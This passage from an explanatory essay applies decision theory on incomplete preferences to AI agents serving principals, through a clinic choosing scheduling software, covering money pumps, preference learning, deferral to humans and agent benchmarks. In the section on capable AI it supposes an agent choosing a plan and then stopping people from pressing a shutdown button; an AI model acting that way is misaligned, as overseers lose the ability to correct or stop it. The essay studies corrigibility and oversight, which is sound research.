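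The outcome also depends on where the agent starts. If one clinic has A and an identical clinic has B, both agents will refuse to swap, so each clinic will keep whichever system it happened to buy first. A supplier could exploit this by installing A as a free trial, because the agent would then need a positive reason to remove it. Inertia does not help a clinic choose between A and B if it has no system yet and prefers both to having none.

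### Remembering what the agent gave up

An agent can avoid these losses if it remembers which options it had earlier. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent rejects any currently acceptable plan that is worse than a plan available earlier. An agent that has traded B for A must therefore refuse to trade A for B-minus, because it could have kept B. The rule only narrows the choice between options that the clinic can't rank, so it never requires the agent to choose something the clinic considers worse.

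The rule also prevents a loss in the series of four offers. An agent that has turned down A will not take A-minus, and an agent that could have kept B will not take B-minus or B-worse, so the clinic ends up with either A or B. If the clinic starts with B-minus, the rule requires the agent to accept A, because keeping B-minus is worse than the plan that leads to B.

The table shows which system the clinic can end up with under each rule.

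| Rule | Starts with B; offers of A, then B-minus for A | Starts with B-minus; offers of A, then B for A |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse any swap that isn't for something worse | A, B or B-minus | A, B or B-minus |
| Inertia at each offer | B | B-minus |
| Gustafsson's precaution | B | A or B |
| Petersen's rule | A or B | A or B |
| Equal weights for both scales | A | A |

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves that an agent following his rule is invulnerable when it knows what will follow from its choices. This holds whether the agent makes a new plan at every step or predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards. When the agent is uncertain what will follow, making a new plan at every step still keeps it invulnerable if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Reasoning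 backwards keeps it invulnerable even without that condition.

Petersen's rule extends one from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule removes every option worse than another, and then every option exactly as good as one already removed. Preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its start if any step is a strict preference. Petersen shows that Bradley's rule alone doesn't guarantee invulnerability for an agent that reasons backwards, so he adds the condition about earlier plans.

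Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which agents stick to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it, but he denies that rationality requires this. Suppose an agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and A-minus. The only objection to A-minus was that A was available and better. A is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking A-minus.

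This has some force for people who choose on their own behalf and want to disregard what they gave up earlier. It has less for an agent acting for a clinic, because the agent has to answer for the whole series of swaps. Managers who had B last month and have B-minus today will not accept that B was already gone, and therefore irrelevant, when the agent gave up A.

The practical drawback is that the agent has to keep records. Suppose two agents both have A and are offered B-minus. The one that used to have B must refuse, but the one that has always had A may accept. An evaluator who sees only the current offer can't tell whether accepting it is a mistake. If the clinic replaces its agent, the new one needs the old one's list of rejected options. Somebody also has to decide whether that list should include a system that the managers turned down before they had an agent.

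The rule also needs an exception for bad luck. If the supplier of A goes bankrupt and only B-minus is left, the agent should take B-minus, even though the clinic once had B.

### The dispute over capable AI systems

Some researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Stephen Omohundro suggested an argument of this kind in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Bales (2023) sets it out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* for AI systems roughly as capable as people. According to the argument, an agent that violates any of the axioms can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and competent systems will not accept such trades. Capable systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximised expected utility. If so, it would be hard to keep an agent respecting a principal's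 incomplete preferences as it became more capable.

Bales concludes that the argument fails, because nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates only continuity. He suspects that the argument for completeness does succeed, at least for someone who wants to predict what a system will do. Elliott Thornley disagrees. He wrote in 2023 that the theorems people usually cite don't show that capable agents must maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, describes agents that satisfy the axioms, and doesn't show that an agent that violates them will lose anything.

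Bales and Thornley disagree partly about which question to answer. Bales wants a model that fits a system's behaviour, while Thornley, according to Bales, wants to know whether the system will really decide by maximising expected utility. Bales adds that a model that fits is of little use unless it helps us predict what the system will do.

Thornley proposes to make AI agents willing to shut down by giving them incomplete preferences, so that they lack a preference between some courses of events in which they shut down at different times. The proposal is of little use if a capable agent will fill in the missing preferences.

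John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *why not subagents* that it will. Their example is a diner who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, the same pattern as B, B-minus and A. They compare an agent like this to a committee whose members can each veto a trade. The members can do better if they agree in advance not to use some of their vetoes. Suppose the clinic has B-minus. The doctors would veto a swap to A because it would lengthen waits, and the receptionists would veto a swap from A to B because it would take up staff time. If both groups agree to let both swaps through, the clinic gets B, which both prefer to B-minus. On this view, an agent that keeps making such agreements will come to act as though its preferences were complete.

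The example is a good argument against inertia, but it doesn't show that the agent needs complete preferences. An agent that follows Petersen's rule also accepts A, without ever having to decide whether A is better than B.

### Whether history makes the agent look decisive

Petersen's rule might still make an agent's preferences look complete over time. An agent that has traded B for A will refuse B-minus from then on, and someone who saw only those two choices could explain both by saying that the agent ranks A above B.

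Petersen replies that we should look at what the rule permitted at the start. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay in one direction against a bucket of water in another. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. The clinic's agent could likewise have kept B.

In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that safety depends on what the agent does after it has chosen a plan. An agent might choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then prevent people from pressing it, even though the rule also permitted a plan in which somebody does. Petersen replied that the options permitted at the start show whether the agent has any preference between them, and that an agent without such a preference has no reason to make one more likely than the other.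 Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to stop the agent from interfering with the button, so Petersen's rule alone was never meant to guarantee that.

Wentworth seems right that a single series of choices can look as if it came from complete preferences, and Petersen seems right that this doesn't make the preferences complete. If the clinic opened ten branches and let the agent choose separately for each, the agent might keep B in some and swap to A in others, and no preference for A over B would explain that. But if the agent always broke ties the same way, its preferences would look complete at every branch.

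Remembering earlier options narrows the agent's choices when unexpected ones appear. Suppose an agent has given up B for A, and the supplier then announces a new system that scores 4.5 for staff time and 7.5 for waiting. The clinic can't rank the new system against A, but the agent must refuse it because it is worse than B. An agent that never had access to B could accept it.

Petersen shows that this narrowing has limits. If the agent's plans continue further than it expected but lead to no new outcomes, no narrowing occurs. If new outcomes appear, the agent can still choose among options that are incomparable with each other, as long as no other option is better than any of them. He also proves that the agent always has at least as many options open as there are groups of comparable options. That result requires comparability to be transitive, and it isn't always transitive for the clinic.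 A system with 3 points on each scale is worse than both A and B, so the clinic can compare that system with each of them, but it can't compare A with B.

### Paying for ever smaller gains in safety

Suppose the clinic's preferences are lexicographic, and the board has again filled the gaps in them by counting points on the two scales equally, so that only continuity fails. None of the pumps described so far can then exploit these preferences, but the agent will pay the same price for smaller and smaller reductions in risk.

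Suppose a supplier sells security upgrades for $1,000 each. The first lowers the yearly probability of a leak by 0.0001, and every further upgrade lowers it by half as much as the one before. An agent that gives strict priority to preventing leaks keeps buying upgrades until the money runs out. After fifty upgrades, the clinic has spent $50,000 and lowered the probability by slightly less than 0.0002. The last forty upgrades cost $40,000 and together prevent fewer than two leaks in ten million years.

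Each upgrade leaves the clinic with something it ranks higher than what it had before, so this isn't a money pump. Gustafsson describes his own argument for continuity as almost a money pump. A person starts with a gamble that is almost certain to turn out well and pays a fixed amount to remove the remaining risk, however small. He considers it irrational to be open to this, though he allows that this is less obvious than the irrationality of being open to a certain loss. He also thinks it would be fanatical to care infinitely more about one outcome than another, because someone who did would pay any finite sum for the smallest change in that outcome's probability.

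The same thing can happen when the top priority is achieving a good outcome. A charity that gives absolute priority to finding a cure would pay a fixed sum for any increase in the chance of finding one, however small, so a seller could collect the money and almost never have to deliver anything.

Bales doubts that capable AI systems would necessarily avoid such trades. An agent that pays a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk, and another penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk, may be acting as its goals require. We therefore have no reason to expect an agent to abandon a strict priority just because it is competent, and the builder has to find out beforehand whether the principal wants one. A simple way is to ask the managers where on the list of upgrades they would stop. If they would stop after ten, an agent that buys the other forty is wasting their money.

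The agent also needs a way to check what it is buying. No clinic can measure whether an upgrade has lowered a yearly probability by one in a billion, so a supplier can claim such a reduction without delivering it. If an agent gives safety strict priority and accepts these claims, it will spend its whole budget on such upgrades and have nothing left for shorter waits.

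## Learning a principal's preferences without forcing an answer

So far, the clinic's agent has known which systems the managers can rank and which they can't. Most AI systems have to learn a principal's preferences from data, and the usual ways of collecting that data don't allow the answer "I can't rank these".

Developers of language models typically have the model write two answers to a request and ask a person to pick the better one. They fit a reward function, which gives each answer a number, to many such picks, and then train the model to write answers that get high numbers. The usual link between the numbers and the picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

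probability of picking X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Here r(X) is the reward of X. The model predicts that people will pick each of two answers half the time if their rewards are equal, and will pick the one with the higher reward 69 percent of the time if the rewards differ by 0.8.

Some datasets allow a third answer, but not the one the managers need. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a comparison as "better", "worse" or "equal". The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements about AI responses, let annotators reject both responses, but only when both are so bad that naming a winner is pointless. Drago, Mussi and colleagues note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) that developers commonly discard a comparison if the person states no preference. If the managers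 declined to rank A and B and a developer discarded the pair, the reward function would still give each system a number, and the resulting ranking would be based entirely on the managers' answers about other pairs.

### What a forced pick records

Benavoli and colleagues model how a person with two utility functions chooses when forced to pick. For each choice, the person draws a random weight from a Beta distribution, combines the two functions using that weight, and picks the option with the higher total. The distribution has an average and a strength parameter, and the higher the strength, the closer the weights stay to the average.

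Suppose the managers' weight on staff time averages one half and the strength is 20, so about 95 percent of the weights fall between 0.29 and 0.71. The managers pick A over B when the weight exceeds 4/9, which happens about 69 percent of the time, and A over B-minus when it exceeds 1/3, which happens about 94 percent of the time. They always pick B over B-minus because B is better at every weight.

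Suppose a learner assumes that the managers have one utility function and make random errors of the same typical size in every comparison. If it assigns utilities of 7 to A, 6.5 to B and 5.5 to B-minus, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, it predicts the following picks.

| Pair | How often the managers pick the first | What the learner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 69% | 69% |
| A and B-minus | 94% | 93% |
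| B and B-minus | 100% | 84% |

Treating the managers' picks as noise around a preference for A fits the first two rows almost perfectly. Only the third row shows that something is wrong, because the managers never make the mistakes the learner predicts. In Benavoli and colleagues' formula, the apparent noise is proportional to the gap between the differences on the two scales. A is 5 points ahead of B on staff time and 4 behind on waiting, so the gap is 9. B is 1 point ahead of B-minus on both, so the gap is zero and there is no noise. A developer who collected many picks for each pair could notice that the managers' picks vary only when the scales conflict. This pattern is much harder to see with one pick per pair.

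An agent that maximises the learned utility will always buy A, although the managers would have picked B almost a third of the time. The model is only one guess about how people break deadlocks, but Benavoli and colleagues point out that other mechanisms also make a rational person look error-prone.

### Acting, doing nothing or deferring

Forced answers also affect whether an agent will let its principal overrule it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with an assistance game, in which the agent's payoff is the human's utility, but only the human knows that utility. Benavoli and colleagues add a stage in which the agent learns from the human's stated preferences. The agent can then carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the plan or stops it.

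Suppose for now that the managers have a single utility, measured in hours saved. The agent thinks a new system is equally likely to save 4 hours a week or to waste 2. Installing it without asking saves 1 hour on average, and doing nothing saves none. The agent can also defer to the managers and let them decide. If they know which it is and never decide wrongly, they will allow the system only if it saves 4 hours, so deferring saves 2 hours on average. If they decide wrongly with probability e, deferring saves 2 − 3e hours on average, which is more than the agent saves by installing the system without asking only if e is below one third.

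If the agent is instead certain that the system saves exactly 1 hour, deferring saves 1 − e hours. The managers can only make things worse, so the agent has no reason to ask them.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version. If the human makes no mistakes, deferring is always optimal for an uncertain agent, and for a certain agent it is as good as the better of the other two options. If the human makes mistakes, deferring is never optimal for a certain agent, and whether it is optimal for an uncertain agent depends on how the mistakes compare with the uncertainty.

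They tested this with 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom gave the agent 30 noisy preferences. One version of the agent kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network does, and it never deferred. Three other versions estimated their own uncertainty by different approximate methods and deferred in some cases. The choice of method made fairly little difference. The simulation gave each human a single utility, so it supports modelling uncertainty but doesn't test what happens when a human has several utilities.

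### How forced answers undermine deferring

The clinic's managers make no mistakes when they pick between A and B, but the learner counts 31 percent of their choices as mistakes. An agent that treats the learned utility as certain calculates that A is better by 0.5 points and that asking the managers would lose about 0.16 points on average, so it installs A without asking.

Making the agent uncertain about the managers' utility function helps only at first. If the managers choose between A and B a hundred times and pick A about 69 times, an agent that assumes a single utility function will become almost sure that the clinic prefers A, even though the managers still have no ranking of the two.

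Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options and having the agent keep several utilities. Assuming that the human follows Bewley's rule of inertia, they show that deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never dominated. This is weaker than the earlier result, in which deferring was optimal. If the clinic has B and the agent defers, the managers will keep B. Installing A instead would save staff time but lengthen waits, so neither action dominates. A builder who wants the agent to ask before replacing B therefore has to add a rule that requires it.

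The result also depends on how the agent compares its options. Suppose a new system is equally likely to gain 10 points on staff time and lose 1 on waiting, or to gain 10 on waiting and lose 1 on staff time. The managers know which it is. In both cases they can't rank the new system above the old one, so they keep the old one and gain nothing. Installing the new system would gain an average of 4.5 points on each scale. Deferring to the managers is therefore undominated if the agent considers each case separately, but worse on both scales if it compares averages.

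The agent's problem is much like Hare's puzzle about the two boxes. The agent can avoid some of the difficulty by asking the clinic's managers in advance whether they would accept an even chance of the two results. They will say yes if they judge lotteries by their average scores.

### Being unsure of a ranking and not having one

An agent can represent its uncertainty by giving each possible utility function a probability. Suppose it is 60 percent sure that the managers weigh the scales equally and 40 percent sure that they give staff time a weight of 0.4 and waiting a weight of 0.6. A's expected score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6.4 = 6.76, and B's is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 6.8 = 6.62. The agent ends up with a single utility function again, which ranks every pair of options.

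Like maximin and minimax regret, this calculation depends on how the functions are scaled. If the second function's scores were ten times as large, the expected scores would be 29.8 for A and 31.1 for B, so the agent would choose B instead of A.

If the principal has a ranking that the agent doesn't know, the agent can assign probabilities to the possible utility functions, choose the option that is best on average, and look for better information. If the principal has no ranking, assigning 60 percent to one function and 40 percent to another doesn't describe anything about the principal, and the agent is better off keeping both functions and reporting that they disagree.

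Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a complete, certain objective. His argument draws on population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions, which are roughly as follows:

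- Making everyone happier and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- If a population contains a happy group and a large enough group of less happy people, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same level of wellbeing somewhere in between.
- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally happy and happier than everyone in the second, the first is better.
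- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

Each condition is plausible, but together they rank populations in a circle. Suppose we start with the very happy population, make its members slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We then give everyone the same wellbeing, just above that of the added people, and finally raise everyone's wellbeing very slightly. The first three conditions imply that the final population is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth.

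Any complete ranking violates at least one of the conditions. Eckersley shows that a ranking with gaps can avoid contradicting any of them, but only if it leaves at least two comparisons in the circle undecided. If only one were undecided, transitivity would determine it from the others.

An agent could instead assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. With n conditions in a circle, at least one is 1/n or more.

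If the agent maximises expected utility over these rankings, it gets a complete ranking again and is certain to violate a condition. Eckersley suggests other rules. Under one of them, the agent takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a large enough margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Leaving a comparison open doesn't fully satisfy the conditions either, but it keeps the agent from acting as if it had resolved it.

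The argument applies to principals whose firm principles conflict, such as a health service that has to weigh the interests of present and future people. The clinic's case is different because any fixed exchange rate between waiting and staff time is consistent with everything the managers have said, although they haven't adopted one.

### Which answers to allow

Drago and colleagues let people give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each answer a score, and the answer with the highest score is the most likely. With two objectives, the score for "the first is better" is half the sum of the differences in utility. The score for "incomparable" is

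γ × (gap between the two differences) / √2 + β

where γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict and β how readily they call options incomparable. For A and B the sum of the differences is 5 − 4 = 1 and the gap is 9, so "incomparable" easily wins unless γ is very small.

If γ is too high, the model can predict "incomparable" even when one system is better on both scales, because the gap can be large without any conflict. For example, if the first system is 10 points ahead on staff time and 1 point ahead on waiting, the gap is again 9. With β at zero and γ at 1, "incomparable" scores 6.4 and "the first is better" scores only 5.5. If γ is too low, the model wrongly predicts a clear preference when a large gain comes with a small loss.

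Allowing the fourth answer also makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss function (one shaped like a single bowl). A program that improves its estimate step by step may therefore settle on a poor one. The developer must also specify the number of objectives in advance.

These difficulties don't rule the approach out. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a simulated person could keep both options when neither was better on both utilities. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered the shapes of the two hidden utilities, but only up to a change of scale that preserves the order. An agent that needs to know how much better one option is than another on either utility would also have to ask about lotteries.

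### Asking for ranges, and when to stop

The managers may be able to give a range of exchange rates even if they can't give a single one. The agent can start by asking about lopsided trades. If they would give up one point of staff time for two points of waiting, a point of waiting is worth at least half a point of staff time. If they would refuse to give up two points of staff time for one point of waiting, a point of waiting is worth at most two points of staff time. The agent then narrows the range from both ends until the managers say they can't tell.

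A has 5 more points for staff time and B has 4 more for waiting, so the two are equally good at a rate of 1.25 points of staff time per point of waiting. The clinic prefers B if the range ends up entirely above 1.25, and A if it ends up entirely below. A range that includes 1.25 confirms that the managers can't rank the two. A direct question about A and B would settle only that pair, but the range also applies to systems that aren't on the market yet, as long as the rate stays the same along both scales.

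Questions take up the managers' time. In the example with the uncertain system, suppose asking takes the equivalent of c hours. Deferring is then worth 2 − 3e − c, so the agent should ask if 3e + c is less than 1. If the managers make one mistake in ten decisions (e = 0.1), the agent should ask if c is less than 0.7.

Benavoli and colleagues show that once asking carries a penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise an agent for asking. Charging by use creates the opposite incentive, because the company earns more from an agent that keeps sending proposals, whether or not asking helps the clinic.

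*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats choosing which questions to ask, and whom to ask, as a problem of using a limited budget well. Many methods ask about whatever the learner is most uncertain about. If the agent measures uncertainty by how unpredictable the answer is, it will keep asking about pairs that the managers can't rank, because their choices between those options stay unpredictable. Once the managers understand both options and have said that they can't compare them, the agent should ask about something else.

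Benavoli and colleagues show that a single principal has no reason to mislead an agent that serves only that principal's preferences. On a committee, however, receptionists who want A could overstate how sure they are of their exchange rate.

### Telling an agent or showing it

A principal can also write down what it wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices as ways of conveying preferences to an AI agent. Their 267 subjects chose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a subject's choices, and another saw only the instructions. Both then predicted the subject's choices in 13 new pairs.

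The agent given past choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the agent given written instructions was right 71 percent of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the subject was right 65 percent of the time, so both kinds of information helped modestly. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions.

The way subjects wrote their instructions seems to explain most of the difference. When Ellis and Huang had the language model write instructions based on a subject's choices, an agent following those instructions was right 73 percent of the time. The model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. The advantage of showing was also larger for subjects whose choices more often violated expected utility theory in the way Allais described.

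The better method varied widely from person to person. Choices worked better for 46 percent of subjects, instructions for 28 percent, and the two did equally well for the rest. Subjects were poor judges of which would work better for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent chose the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. A builder should therefore test both methods on a few held-out decisions instead of asking the principal which one to use.

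When written instructions conflicted with a record of past choices, Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent. A principal who writes down a strict limit therefore can't assume that a model will follow it over that record.

Subjects had to pick one lottery from every pair, so Ellis and Huang's measure treats each pick as a preference. The agent that saw past choices predicted 99 percent of the easy picks but only about 70 percent of the others. Some of its errors may reflect indecision. If the managers pick A over B 69 percent of the time, even an agent that understands them perfectly can't predict more than 69 percent of those picks.

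### Helping a principal form a preference

Sometimes the principal can't answer because it doesn't yet know enough. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that agents should help people construct preferences as well as ask for them. They divide product features into three types: those a buyer can state a preference about when asked, such as price; those a buyer may need to see examples of before judging, such as style; and those a buyer may need explained before caring about them, such as the type of fabric.

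In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features each. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The agent succeeds if the shopper then picks the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but only 27.6 percent of the time when it had to help the shopper develop them. None of the five models tested scored above 56 percent on any type of product. Some reports left out features the shopper needed to know, and in some conversations the shopper learned too little to recognise the right item.

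The benchmark assumes that each shopper has a hidden target item, so every gap in the shopper's preferences is due to ignorance and has a correct answer. The clinic's managers have no such target when they compare A and B, so an explanation can't reveal one. In the sweater study, any written preference counted as success, so some answers may have been invented on the spot.

An agent that helps people form preferences can also influence those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research showing that people's preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options, and concludes that asking about preferences is itself an intervention. An agent that demonstrates system A at the reception desk on the clinic's busiest morning will probably hear that staff time matters most. The agent should demonstrate each system both in situations where the system does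 well and in ones where it does badly, and still accept "I can't say" afterwards.

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued in 2024 against the assumption that AI should maximise human preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops related criticisms. A ranking doesn't record why someone holds it, so a considered value looks the same as an impulse or the effect of social pressure. Nobody can ask about every possible comparison, and choosing which ones to ask about already requires some idea of what people value.

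They propose richer models that record values together with the reasons for them, but concede that this work is still mostly theoretical. A builder can adopt part of the idea now by asking the managers for their reasons. If they care about waiting times because some patients arrive in pain, the agent knows to look for a system that sees those patients first. It could not have learned this from a record of the managers' choices between A and B.

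## Scoring an agent when there is no single correct utility function

Once an agent has learned what it can about the managers' preferences, we need to judge how well it serves them. Many tests of AI agents fix a utility function and measure how far the expected utility of the agent's choice falls below the highest available.

A single utility function works well for scoring some tasks. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that schedule meetings or buy products for a user, and one of its two metrics is the value the agent captures for that user. Agents running on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly all their tasks, but in price negotiations most of them gave almost all the gains to the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly tests whether procurement agents advance their principals' economic interests, using a game-theoretic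 equilibrium as the benchmark. Someone buying a given product wants a lower price, so one function describes that buyer well enough for a low score to indicate a real failure.

### Right answers derived from the axioms

Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality Report Cards*, set out to test economic rationality in general. They listed 64 abilities that a rational agent should have, from adding numbers to choosing an auction format, and produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions covering 49 of them. Each question has one correct answer. They based the answers on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and, where the axioms leave a question open, assumed that utility is linear in money, so the agent ignores risk and considers only the average payoff.

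GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 14 models tested, answered 64 percent of the questions correctly. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 of the questions to three newer models. All three scored between 80 and 82 percent, so the test barely distinguished them.

One of the 64 abilities is completeness, which Raman and colleagues define as being able to either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. By that standard, an agent that correctly reports that the clinic's managers can't rank A and B lacks this ability.

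The list also includes avoiding the endowment effect, meaning that the most an agent would pay for something should equal the least it would accept to sell it. Bewley's inertia breaks this rule when preferences are incomplete. In the earlier example of a person who can't rank a coin toss for $100 against sums between $35 and $45, an agent that follows inertia on her behalf would buy the toss for about $35 at most and sell it for about $45 at least. The benchmark counts that difference as a bias, although it follows directly from her preferences.

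The questions about the axioms don't cover continuity, so an agent with an absolute priority could pass them all. (What Raman and colleagues call independence is also a different requirement from the axiom about mixtures. It says that adding a third option shouldn't change how the agent ranks the first two.)

They don't claim that their answers suit every situation, and they let users skip abilities or reverse which answer counts as correct. Someone testing the clinic's agent could drop the completeness questions. That would remove an unfair penalty, but the tester would still have no way to score a choice among A, B and C.

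### Trade-offs without a right answer

Fish and colleagues use two kinds of test. One kind, the benchmark, has a best answer. In the procurement benchmark, for instance, an agent with a budget proposes a purchase plan in each of 100 rounds and then learns how good the plan was according to a formula it can't see. A score of 70 means that its plans provide, on average, 30 percent less utility than the best plan. Scoring the agent this way assumes that the hidden formula is the principal's utility function.

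Some tests, called litmus tests, have no best answer. In one, an agent repeatedly assigns workers to tasks for a company. Giving the larger tasks to the more productive workers raises revenue, while spreading the tasks evenly keeps the workers' pay equal. The agent is told about both goals but not how to weigh them against each other. Scores range from 0 for equality to 1 for efficiency, and a higher score is neither better nor worse. GPT-4o scored 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.16.

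A litmus test therefore doesn't require any assumption about how the principal would weigh the goals, which suits the clinic. Each test comes with a reliability score, because an agent's position between two goals means little if the agent can't pursue either. In the test with the workers, this score measures how well the agent does when told to pursue a single goal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored above 0.9.

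But an agent that can pursue either goal alone may still be wasteful when it has to balance them. It could choose an assignment that yields less revenue and less equal pay than another. That would be a mistake for anyone who cares about both goals, and a measure of the agent's leanings isn't designed to detect it.

### Deciding whether to delegate

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model a principal's choice of whether to use an agent at all, given uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, values and reach (the range of decisions it would face). They assume that both principal and agent maximise expected utility. They concede that this rarely holds in practice, but defend it as a standard for rational delegation.

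In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Her agent, Bob, can rule out one of the two numbers that aren't in the box, but he decides by his own payoff, which is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. If Bob decides, Alice gets about 1.92 on average, so his extra information doesn't quite make up for his different values and she should decide for herself.

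The paper's score adds up the expected losses from wrong decisions and subtracts the expected gains from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −2. Bob's published score is −0.92, but that omits two gains listed in the paper's table. Including them gives him −1.83, still worse than Alice.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement. For Alice to delegate them all to Bob, she would have to agree with his rankings if she learned exactly what he believes and values. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement, because an agent with somewhat different values may still do better than the principal if it knows more or has better options.

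The clinic could not use this score as it stands, because the score works only if every result is a gain or a loss, and the managers regard replacing B with A as neither.

### What a single function gets wrong

Suppose an evaluator grades the clinic's agent by weighting waiting and staff time equally. Among the four equally safe systems, an agent that selects A gets 14 points and one that selects B gets 13, although the clinic doesn't prefer A to B. If a point of waiting counted for 1.5 points of staff time, the agent that selects A would score one point lower instead.

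If the function is an Aumann utility, which respects all the preferences the principal does have, a top score still shows that the agent's choice was undominated, because any system the clinic preferred to it would have scored higher. A lower score doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. B falls short of the top score because of the weights, while B-minus falls short partly because the clinic prefers B to it, and the total doesn't show which reason applies.

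An evaluator might try to avoid weights by counting each metric as one vote. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show that such votes can form a cycle when used to compare language models. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length. Each model therefore lost to another by two votes to one. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined.

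Averaging each model's rank across the metrics prevents cycles, but adding one more model can then reverse the order of two others, as happened in 44 subjects. Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking, so an evaluator can check for them before voting. A vote between the clinic's two scales ends in a tie whenever they disagree.

### Penalising only real errors

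A fairer score penalises a choice only if another available option is better under every utility function in the principal's set. For each alternative Y to the chosen option X, the evaluator finds the smallest advantage that any function in the set gives Y. The score is the largest of these figures:

gap(X) = max over Y of [ min over u of ( EU(Y) − EU(X) ) ]

or zero if that is negative. *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits* (2026) credits this measure, usually called the Pareto gap, to work that Drugan and Nowé published in 2013. If the set contains only one function, the gap is the ordinary shortfall in expected utility.

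B beats B-minus by 1 point on both scales, so B-minus has a gap of 1. A is 6 points ahead of B-minus on staff time but 3 behind on waiting, so A doesn't increase the gap. No system beats A, B or C on both scales, so all three have a gap of 0.

| Choice | Shortfall, equal weights | Shortfall, waiting × 1.5 | Gap | Gap if mixtures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
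| C | 1.1 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B-minus | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column also compares each choice with lotteries over the menu. A lottery that gives A with a probability of about 0.46 and B otherwise averages 7.28 for staff time and 6.18 for waiting. It beats C by 0.28 on both scales, so the receptionists and the doctors would both acknowledge the loss from choosing C. This gap is also the least that C can fall short of the best option under any weighting whose weights add up to one. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026) point out in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* that, in general, the gap never exceeds the shortfall under any such weighting.

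Whether mixtures should count depends on whether the principal would accept a coin toss. Elahi and colleagues give an example with three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No weighting selects the third option, but it is the only acceptable one if the user later needs at least 0.3 on both scales. Similarly, if the clinic needed at least 5.5 on both scales, C would be the only acceptable system, and a coin toss between A and B would always select an unacceptable one.

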